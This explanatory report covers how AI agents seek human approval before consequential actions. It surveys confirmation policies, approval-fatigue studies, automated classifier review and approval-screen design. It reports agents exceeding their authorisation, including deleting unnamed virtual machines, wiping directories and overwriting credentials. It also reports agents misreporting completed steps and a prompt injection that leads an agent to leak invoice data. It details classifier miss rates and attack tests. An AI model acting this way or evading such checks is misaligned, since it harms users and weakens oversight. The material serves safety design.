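Drafts suit emails and documents because the agent does nearly all the work and the user reads the result before sending it. Stopping a process or granting access can't be drafted in this way. If the agent refuses to act, the whole value of the action is lost, and the user may then do it by hand, perhaps no more carefully than the agent would have. Refusal makes sense when the loss would be very large and the reviewer is unlikely to catch a mistake, as in the unprotected deletion above.

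### Rules in use

The Model Context Protocol's advice that a person should always be able to deny a tool call is modest. A program that never asks for approval arguably follows it if it has a working stop button and the user is watching and can press the button in time.

OpenAI was more specific with Operator, sorting tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was to ask before completing purchases, sending emails and deleting calendar events, among other actions. It was to refuse to buy or sell stocks or carry out banking transactions. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

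The five serious errors in OpenAI's trial show how hard it is to write such a list. Two of them, an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong food order, involved types of action that OpenAI names. In two others, the agent wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk. The fifth was a medication reminder with the wrong date. Adding a reminder destroys nothing and sends nothing to anyone else. The date can be corrected in seconds, but that helps only if the user notices the error before missing a dose. A rule based only on whether an action is reversible would let the agent add the reminder without approval.

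*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that combines fixed labels with case-by-case judgement. Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft for studying how people supervise agents. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since a button can open a menu or place an order, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval.

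This spares users from confirming every click, but it makes the system depend on the judge. A wrong "never" label is more dangerous than a wrong "maybe" because "never" makes the system skip both the judge and the user. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for when an agent should interrupt someone to ask for help. They aimed to interrupt as little as possible and settled on the agent's instructions through informal use.

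Huang and Zhou propose a stricter default. Their gate has deny and allow rules like Claude Code's, and a person must approve any action that matches neither. If a company connects a new tool and forgets to classify it, every call to it needs approval, whereas a list of actions that require confirmation would let every call through.

Before GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains the model to follow a written policy supplied with each conversation, which combines OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions with rules that developers can customise. This flexibility is useful because L and c are different for a company that handles payments and one that sorts photographs. However, an operator can also choose fewer confirmations for speed while its users bear the losses. OpenAI did not offer users the same control at launch.

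### What a confirmation rate measures

OpenAI has published how often its agents ask when its policy requires them to:

| System | General rate | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | | |
| Operator with the o3 model, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The original test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories, and OpenAI (2025) used the same test for the May update. The later figures don't form a trend with these. In July, OpenAI listed the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%, below the rates it had first published, and said that limitations in the evaluation made ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate. The March 2026 figures come from a new version of the test. In all three later releases, the agents almost always asked before payments, but asked less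 reliably before the wider range of actions.

These rates measure recall, which is how often the agent asks for confirmation when it is needed. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be impractical to use, so a full evaluation would also report how often the agent asks unnecessarily. OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a separate behaviour in its models and had earlier found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

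An agent that asks before most risky actions can still miss at least one in many tasks. If it asks 94% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will ask before every action in a task with ten risky actions only about 54% of the time. Even if an agent asked before all 100 payments in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

Recall measures how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should, but not whether the user then catches the mistake. OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's errors by about 90%. If Operator asked in 92% of the relevant cases, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown to produce that reduction. If they caught 13.6%, the reduction would be about 13%.

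Either the model or the harness can ask for approval. OpenAI's figures are for a model trained to pause, and a prompt injection that changes the model's behaviour may also stop it from asking. A harness that holds every payment call for approval doesn't rely on the model to ask, but it has to recognise which actions are payments. That is easy when the agent calls a tool named `make_payment` and much harder when it clicks buttons on a web page.

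### Sandboxes or more approvals

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say its users are split. Developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while enterprise adopters want more tool annotations. Clients mainly use these annotations to trigger confirmations, but some enterprises may want more of them in order to block actions outright or ask users to confirm fewer actions.

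The developers have a good argument where the possible damage is internal. A sandbox that gives the agent a copy of the files reduces L for every action at once, including those a tired reviewer would have approved. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of containment, from isolated processes and files to network restrictions and spending caps. They cite OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent whose sandbox makes a fully automatic mode possible. These layers can also limit the damage from a series of actions that would each look harmless in an approval request.

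A sandbox protects by restricting access, but many tasks require it. If the agent has to email the accountant, the sandbox must allow outgoing email. The company can restrict which addresses the agent can email, but the sandbox can't check whether the email contains the right figures or another customer's data. The same problem arises with payments and public posts, where a mistaken action may use the same permitted channel as a correct one.

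The two sides are partly talking about different work. A coding agent that edits a disposable copy of a project needs few confirmations, if any, until its changes leave the copy. An agent that handles correspondence contacts outsiders all day. For tasks that mix the two, a company can let the agent work freely in a sandbox and require approval before it publishes or sends anything or makes a payment, so that the reviewer makes a few important decisions instead of dozens of trivial ones.

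### Does an explicit request already count as approval?

A user who has just told an agent to delete some emails may be irritated if it asks whether to delete them. The irritation is partly justified, because the request is strong evidence that the user wants the deletion, and a pointless question makes the user less attentive to later ones.

OpenAI nevertheless trained Operator to ask in such cases. In one example, the user tells Operator to send an email requesting a password reset, and Operator drafts the message and asks whether to send it. In the other, the user asks it to delete all emails under the "GitHub Notifications" label in a Gmail account, and Operator selects them and asks before deleting.

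The case for asking for approval is clearer with the password email than with the deletion. The user asked for the email but hadn't seen its wording, so they could not have approved the wording when they made the request. For the deletion, the user named the label and said "all", but the agent may have selected the wrong messages, and the user may not remember what is under that label.

A request therefore lowers p, but not to zero. An agent can act on the wrong target even after explicit authorisation, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it substituted other virtual machines for the three the user had named. A harness could compare the names in the tool call with those in the user's message, proceed if they match exactly and ask if they don't. The harness has to use the user's own message, because a prompt injection can also contain an explicit request.

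Confirmation can still be worthwhile when there is an exact match. Suppose the match reduces p to 0.1%, with the remaining risk coming from users who asked for the wrong thing. With a possible loss of $20,000 and the other values unchanged, asking prevents an average loss of $2.72 and costs about $1.50, so the agent should still ask. If the possible loss is $1,000, the benefit falls to $0.14 and the agent should proceed without asking.

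Horvitz made a similar distinction in LookOut. When a user clicked an icon to request an appointment, the program filled in its best guess at the date and time but left the user to edit and save the entry. Likewise, the office manager's instruction shows approval for sending the accountant a summary, but not for its wording, which the manager has not yet read.

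## How carefully people review approval requests, and how automated review compares

The case for confirming the office manager's deletion depended heavily on the 13.6% chance that the reviewer catches an unwanted action. If the reviewer catches only 5% of mistakes, the loss at which asking becomes worthwhile rises from about $2,200 to about $6,000, and if the reviewer catches none, no loss is large enough to justify asking.

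Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many requests, most of them harmless. It can lower the detection rate because people read each request less carefully or change their settings so that fewer requests appear.

### Earlier studies of software warnings

People were approving software requests out of habit long before they used agents. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve variations. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those before. People consented less often when the request was polite or when the button made clear that the choice was voluntary.

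Phone users paid little attention to permissions either. Before installing an app, Android used to show a final screen listing everything the app wanted to access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory as they installed apps on their own phones. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory study, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

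A fifth of the laboratory participants could still describe a time when an app's permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect other users by posting warnings in app reviews. An agent's request lacks that protection because it concerns one user's files and usually nobody else sees it.

Browser warnings worked much better. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Firefox and Chrome to study how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings while browsing normally. Users ignored the warning and continued to the website at these rates:

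| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct, but certificate warnings are often false alarms. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm a website's identity, often because the owner has configured the site badly. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about the most common certificate error but only 57.4% of those about expired certificates, and they clicked through the more common warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue.

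The difference between the browsers shows how much design can matter. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, so its figures leave out many warnings that users would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers' certificate figures. Extra clicks seemed to matter little. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings three times as often as Firefox users, even though doing so took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

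Nearly all of an agent's approval requests concern actions the user wants, so they resemble certificate warnings more than malware warnings. Asking less often might therefore help, but adding a second "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help much.

### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 200 is unwanted, as in the office manager's example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests.

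The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that people will read a request and object when it concerns a decision they care about. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangers they spot.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad, such as allowing any command that starts Python. Someone may add that rule just to run tests, but a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger.

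62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used bypass mode, which skips approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users can't catch mistakes in the commands these settings cover before they run.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with approvals switched off.) Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request told the user too little. A few reports involved both.

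In one case, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another, the approval request showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script. Approving it authorised whatever code the script contained, so even an attentive user could not have judged the request from the command alone.

These counts don't show how often approvals fail, because people post about disasters and rarely about uneventful sessions. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. An AI agent also labelled most of the reports, although the researchers classified 100 by hand first and reviewed the agent's labels afterward. The harness contributed to the problem in 218 reports and the model in 168, so inattentive users are only part of the cause.

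Zhong and colleagues built a file system that reduces the need for approvals by holding an agent's changes until the user accepts them at the end of the session. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The user can review what happened to the files instead of guessing what a command will do, but the system can't undo a sent email.

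### One dangerous request among many

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous requests people miss, so researchers have to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

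Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through the most requests may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Together they caught 943, including those that both blocked. If these testers had checked every command the automated reviewer allowed, the detection rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

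The testers had no stake in the code, which probably made them less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of certificate warnings in which 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. Developers protecting their own systems would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even three times that rate would be less than half the software's.

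People are also bad at noticing that someone has tampered with the agent they are using. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants three tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, they asked the participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Each participant had received one of three kinds of warning:

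| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. With the opening notice, technical experts noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants (6.8% compared with 9.6%).

Interruptions helped most when the output was easy to check. In a web search task, the rate rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The warnings could also backfire, as participants who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the problem often said they now trusted the agent more.

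The comparison between warnings is shaky because Li and colleagues report two incompatible sets of group sizes, roughly 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The study measured whether people notice odd output rather than whether they refuse permission requests. Noticing odd output still matters for approvals because users often rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

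### How auto mode reviews an action

The classifier in auto mode is itself a language model, and it doesn't review every call. According to Anthropic, a call goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules, but ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Otherwise, a rule allowing every Python command would let those commands skip the classifier.
2. Tools that only read or search files go ahead. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can normally review them through version control.
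3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast first stage gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, a second stage examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. It then either blocks the call or lets it through.
5. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user to ask, it stops.

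Allowing project edits without review saves time but can also allow harmful ones. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents in other harnesses using this kind of access to overwrite credential files and discard uncommitted work, which version control can't restore.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's tools, which keeps most prompt injections away from it. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The drawback is that the classifier has less information. For example, if the agent tries to stop a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

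More than twenty default rules describe what to block, with a few exceptions. The classifier also considers what the user asked for, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier is supposed to block this because the job might belong to someone else. A similar check might have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deleting virtual machines that the user had not named.

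The office manager's nightly job would raise two of the default concerns, which are scheduled jobs that an agent installs and data sent to a service the user never specified. The manager asked for a nightly run, which supports allowing the schedule. Nobody asked for a monitoring service, so the classifier has good reason to block the agent from sending logs to one.

The classifier is designed never to approve sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this must either leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other prohibitions. These rules work only if the classifier recognises the action, and an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

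### How far to trust the test results

Anthropic published these error rates for that earlier version:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

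The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of those actions were in the test because an employee had already caught and refused them.

The later 89% result is hard to interpret on its own because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier or the testers blocked in that experiment. The 0.4% rate comes from different commands and an earlier version. Even at that rate, a session with 100 reviewed calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one needless block, assuming the errors are independent. That is tolerable if Claude can usually continue another way.

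Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This doesn't show that auto mode caused fewer accidents, because the systems may have flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. If they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, flagged sessions with such harm would make up 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The users of each mode may also have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.

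Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Working with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic found and fixed weaknesses in the classifier, which reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks used to measure these rates had also guided the fixes, so the results on attacks that Anthropic never received are more informative. Among those attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

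Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The effect of automated review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's own automated reviewer was on. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

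Anthropic has a commercial interest in all these results, since it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% in the experiment with paid testers is wide enough to be good evidence that hurried approvals offer little protection. The experiment doesn't show that the classifier is better than an attentive person who knows the system, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

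### What a person knows that the classifier does not

Wang and colleagues argue that automated review can't replace the user, because only the user can supply the details missing from a request. For example, the office manager knows whether the nightly deletion should include the archive, but the classifier has only the manager's request and the agent's tool call.

The classifier's mistakes support this argument. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to replace the project's history with a forced push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change worth its side effects.

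Wang and colleagues also object that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the model that supervises it. Auto mode partly addresses this by keeping tool results away from the classifier. They also argue from industry practice that, in April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That argument is weaker now because auto mode does something close to this, and Claude Code made it the default four months later.

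The testers who had already answered fifty requests rarely applied what they knew. One solution is to use the classifier to select which requests the user sees. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 50 of them are unwanted. A classifier that catches 89% of unwanted actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others would send the user only about 85 requests, and more than half of those, about 45, would be for unwanted actions. The other five or six unwanted actions would go through without anyone seeing them. This calculation combines results from different tests, so it is a rough guide.

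Auto mode, by contrast, usually lets Claude try another approach before involving the user. This avoids interruptions, but the user may never get to explain what they meant.

Automated review also makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. If the manager approves the wrong deletion, the company knows who decided and can find out what they saw. If the classifier allows it, nobody decided to delete those particular files. The manager wrote the instruction, the IT department permitted auto mode and Anthropic built the classifier.

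This is a weak reason to keep asking people to approve everything. A manager who clicks "yes" for the hundredth time that day may take the blame for a mistake they had little chance of catching. It makes more sense for the operator to answer for what it lets the classifier decide, and for people to approve the few actions that need their judgement.

Many users will now have automated review without choosing it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already set another mode. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week, and that enterprise administrators would be told before the default changed for their accounts. The published safety figures cover only Claude Code, so people who use other Claude apps to manage email and documents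 will be relying on a reviewer whose known error rates come mostly from programming.

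## What an approval request must show, and what the approval covers

Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a mistake in details that the approval request leaves out. If the request shows only "Allow delete_files?", the office manager can't tell which folder the agent has chosen.

An approval is useful only if the manager understands what will happen and the harness then does exactly that.

### What a request can contain

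| Item | In the running example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `delete_files` | The agent is deleting files the user wanted to archive |
| Exact arguments | The folder and the age limit | The wrong folder |
| Affected items | A list of 214 files | A file that fits the rule but should stay |
| Recipient | The accountant's full address | The other accountant |
| Reversibility | No backup exists | A loss the user expected to be able to undo |
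| Original instruction | The manager's own words | A task that the agent has changed or widened |
| Earlier steps | The files behind the summary | Private data inside a harmless-looking attachment |

Showing a command's arguments only helps if the reviewer can tell what they refer to. When GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories, the command contained a variable whose name didn't reveal which folder it pointed to. The harness should show that folder. When a command runs a script, the reviewer also needs to know what the script does.

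The user's original instruction is most useful right next to the arguments. If a request had shown the user's list of virtual machines directly above GPT-5.6 Sol's list, the substitution would have been hard to miss.

*User authorized actions* (2025), design guidance from Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, recommends a title that names the tool or command and a short description of its effect. Parameters can go in an expandable section to keep the request short. That works for a tool that only lists open code changes, but a request to run `delete_files` should always show the folder, because the user's decision depends mostly on which folder it is.

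### A permitted email with forbidden contents

Some mistakes aren't visible in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to email `report.csv` to the auditor.

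The user allows the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the attachment's file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who checks all three has no reason to refuse, but approving the email discloses the information the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the email to an earlier step. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from the call alone.

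### Four approval screens

To find out what reviewers need to see, Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one screen to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took the agent up to 12 steps.

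The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also quoted the user's original restriction and listed every earlier event in chronological order.

The fourth screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected them. For the auditor's email, text just above the buttons said that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending the email would transfer the attachment to the auditor. The reviewer could open the events behind that statement. The screen didn't state that the email broke the restriction, because that would have given these reviewers information that the log lacked.

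| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 when the fourth screen organised the same material. The third screen introduced the restriction and the log together, so it is unclear from the study which helped more.

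The benefit of organising the facts is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, after adjusting for task type and length, trial order and differences between participants. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The evidence for time saved is slightly stronger, at about five seconds per decision with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

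People using the fourth screen refused 7 more legitimate requests out of 120 than with the first screen, and 37 more unsafe ones. The fuller screens may have made people more reluctant to approve any request, but that can't explain most of the result.

Needless refusals matter more in ordinary use, where nearly every request is legitimate. In the office manager's example, one deletion request in 200 is unwanted, and refusing a wanted one costs $50. If the study's rates held there, needless refusals would cost about $2.90 more per request with the fourth screen than with the first. Ignoring the extra 17 seconds of reading, the fourth screen would be worth using if approving an unwanted deletion cost more than about $1,900. The true threshold is probably higher, because half the requests the volunteers saw, on average, contained a violation, which gave them good reason to look hard.

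The fourth screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the combined statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress a long chain too much and that a small diagram might work better.

### Working out the consequence automatically

The volunteers saw statements that were assumed to be correct. In real use, software has to determine where an attachment came from before it can display that information.

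Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor marks the file as derived from everything the agent used to make it. If the agent builds a report from a customer export and a price list, the monitor lists both as sources, even if nothing from the price list ended up in the report.

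The monitor can't decide the auditor's case from the data's origins alone, because legitimate totals also come from raw invoice rows. It also has to consider what the agent did with those rows. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record has gaps, "unknown".

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, or 89.2%. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. Among 120 legitimate actions, it wrongly flagged five and returned "unknown" for two.

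The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself. One agent then did something forbidden in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

When the monitor had the user's own restriction, it caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without it, the monitor caught only 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A generic warning that an email has an attachment is a poor substitute for the user's specific restriction, "totals only".

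These results come from 24 attack designs, each repeated with variations, and from two small open models. The monitor also needs a complete record of events, which a company may not have if its agent works across several outside services. When the researchers removed part of the record, detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 64%. Blocking every "unknown" case then reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person instead and telling that person what evidence is missing.

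### Faster review and false confidence

A person who relies on a summary also relies on whatever produced it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how this reliance affects people checking the finished work of the Microsoft prototype Magentic-UI.

Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent's answers to research questions were correct. For half of the questions, they had the agent's usual record of steps and screenshots. For the other half, they used a new interface that added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

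With the new interface, people took 229.6 seconds on average to correctly identify a wrong answer, down from 270.8. Their overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) to 37 (77.1%). But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 without it.

The checklist may have caused some of this. The researchers prepared it from the agent's record, so requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met appeared with a green tick. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when it had added only two.

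People also tended to trust an answer because the steps behind it looked sensible. In another of the team's studies, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between designs, so the comparison is rough.

Each study had only twelve participants, so none of these differences is well established, and the participants were checking finished answers, not actions awaiting approval. Still, the confidence result is a reason to be careful with summaries in approval requests. A line such as "Backup: yes" should come from the backup system. If the harness can't determine whether a backup exists, the request should show the status as unknown.

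### Tying the approval to the action

Once the manager has understood and approved a request, the harness must apply that approval only to the requested action. Otherwise, the approval can be applied to an action the manager never saw.

This is why the harness, not the model, should write the request. A confused or manipulated model can describe one action and call another. A harness can build the description from the arguments it is about to execute, in five steps:

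1. It replaces anything indirect in the tool call with its actual value. A variable becomes a folder, "older than 90 days" becomes a list of 214 files, and "the accountant" becomes an email address.
2. It stores this version and writes the request from it. If the agent has added an explanation, the harness displays it separately and labels it as the agent's.
3. If the user agrees, the harness records the approval for the stored version alone.
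4. Immediately before acting, it checks that nothing has changed. If a file, an address or an attachment is different, the approval lapses and the user receives a new request.
5. It carries out the action once and marks the approval as used. If the user doesn't answer in time, the request expires and nothing happens.

The first step matters because the same deletion call selects different files each night. An attachment's contents can also change while its name stays the same, so the harness has to compare the contents too.

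An expiry time protects the user against changes that the harness doesn't check. For example, a colleague might start relying on one of the exports an hour after the manager agreed to delete it. Cloudscape Design System recommends cancelling an unanswered request and telling the user what didn't happen, as in "This request expired. Nothing was deployed."

Making each approval single-use complicates retries. The harness can safely repeat a failed deletion with the same list of files. Before it resends an email, it should check whether the original was sent, and ask the user again if it can't tell.

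Requiring a new request after any change to an action is simpler and safer than letting the harness go ahead when the action has become smaller. Sending only two of three contract documents, for example, could mislead the recipient. Strict matching will sometimes cause a tiresome second request, such as when one of the 214 files has already gone.

### The precedent in payment law

European payment law has much the same rule, called "dynamic linking", for banks that must verify a customer's identity for a remote electronic payment. Article 5 of the 2018 regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

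The law does not require a particular technique. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the possibilities.

Guidance for payments follows the same principle. In the FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), the service that will carry out a transaction sends the user the details as it has them and collects an answer for that transaction alone. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls the rule that users must be shown these details "What You See Is What You Sign" and recommends separate credentials for each transaction.

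Tying a payment to an amount and a payee doesn't protect a customer who has been deceived about its purpose, even if they confirmed the correct amount and account number. EU lawmakers are preparing a successor law that deals with some of these losses. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), it would require a full refund when a fraudster has posed as the customer's bank, provided the customer promptly tells the bank and reports the fraud to the police.

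An agent's actions are also harder to describe fully than payments. The amount and payee capture most of what a bank transfer does, but the auditor's email would pass an equivalent check on recipient and file name. Approval of an email has to cover its contents, and the reviewer may need to know where they came from.

### One step, a whole plan or a standing rule

The manager could approve each action as it comes up, approve the agent's plan at the start, or set a rule that covers future actions. Each choice leaves something unreviewed:

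| Approval | What the user reviews | What nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A single action and its arguments | Its connection with earlier steps, unless the request includes them |
| Whole plan | The goal and the main steps | The final arguments, the text the agent writes, and choices it makes on the way |
| Standing rule | A category of actions | Every individual action in that category |

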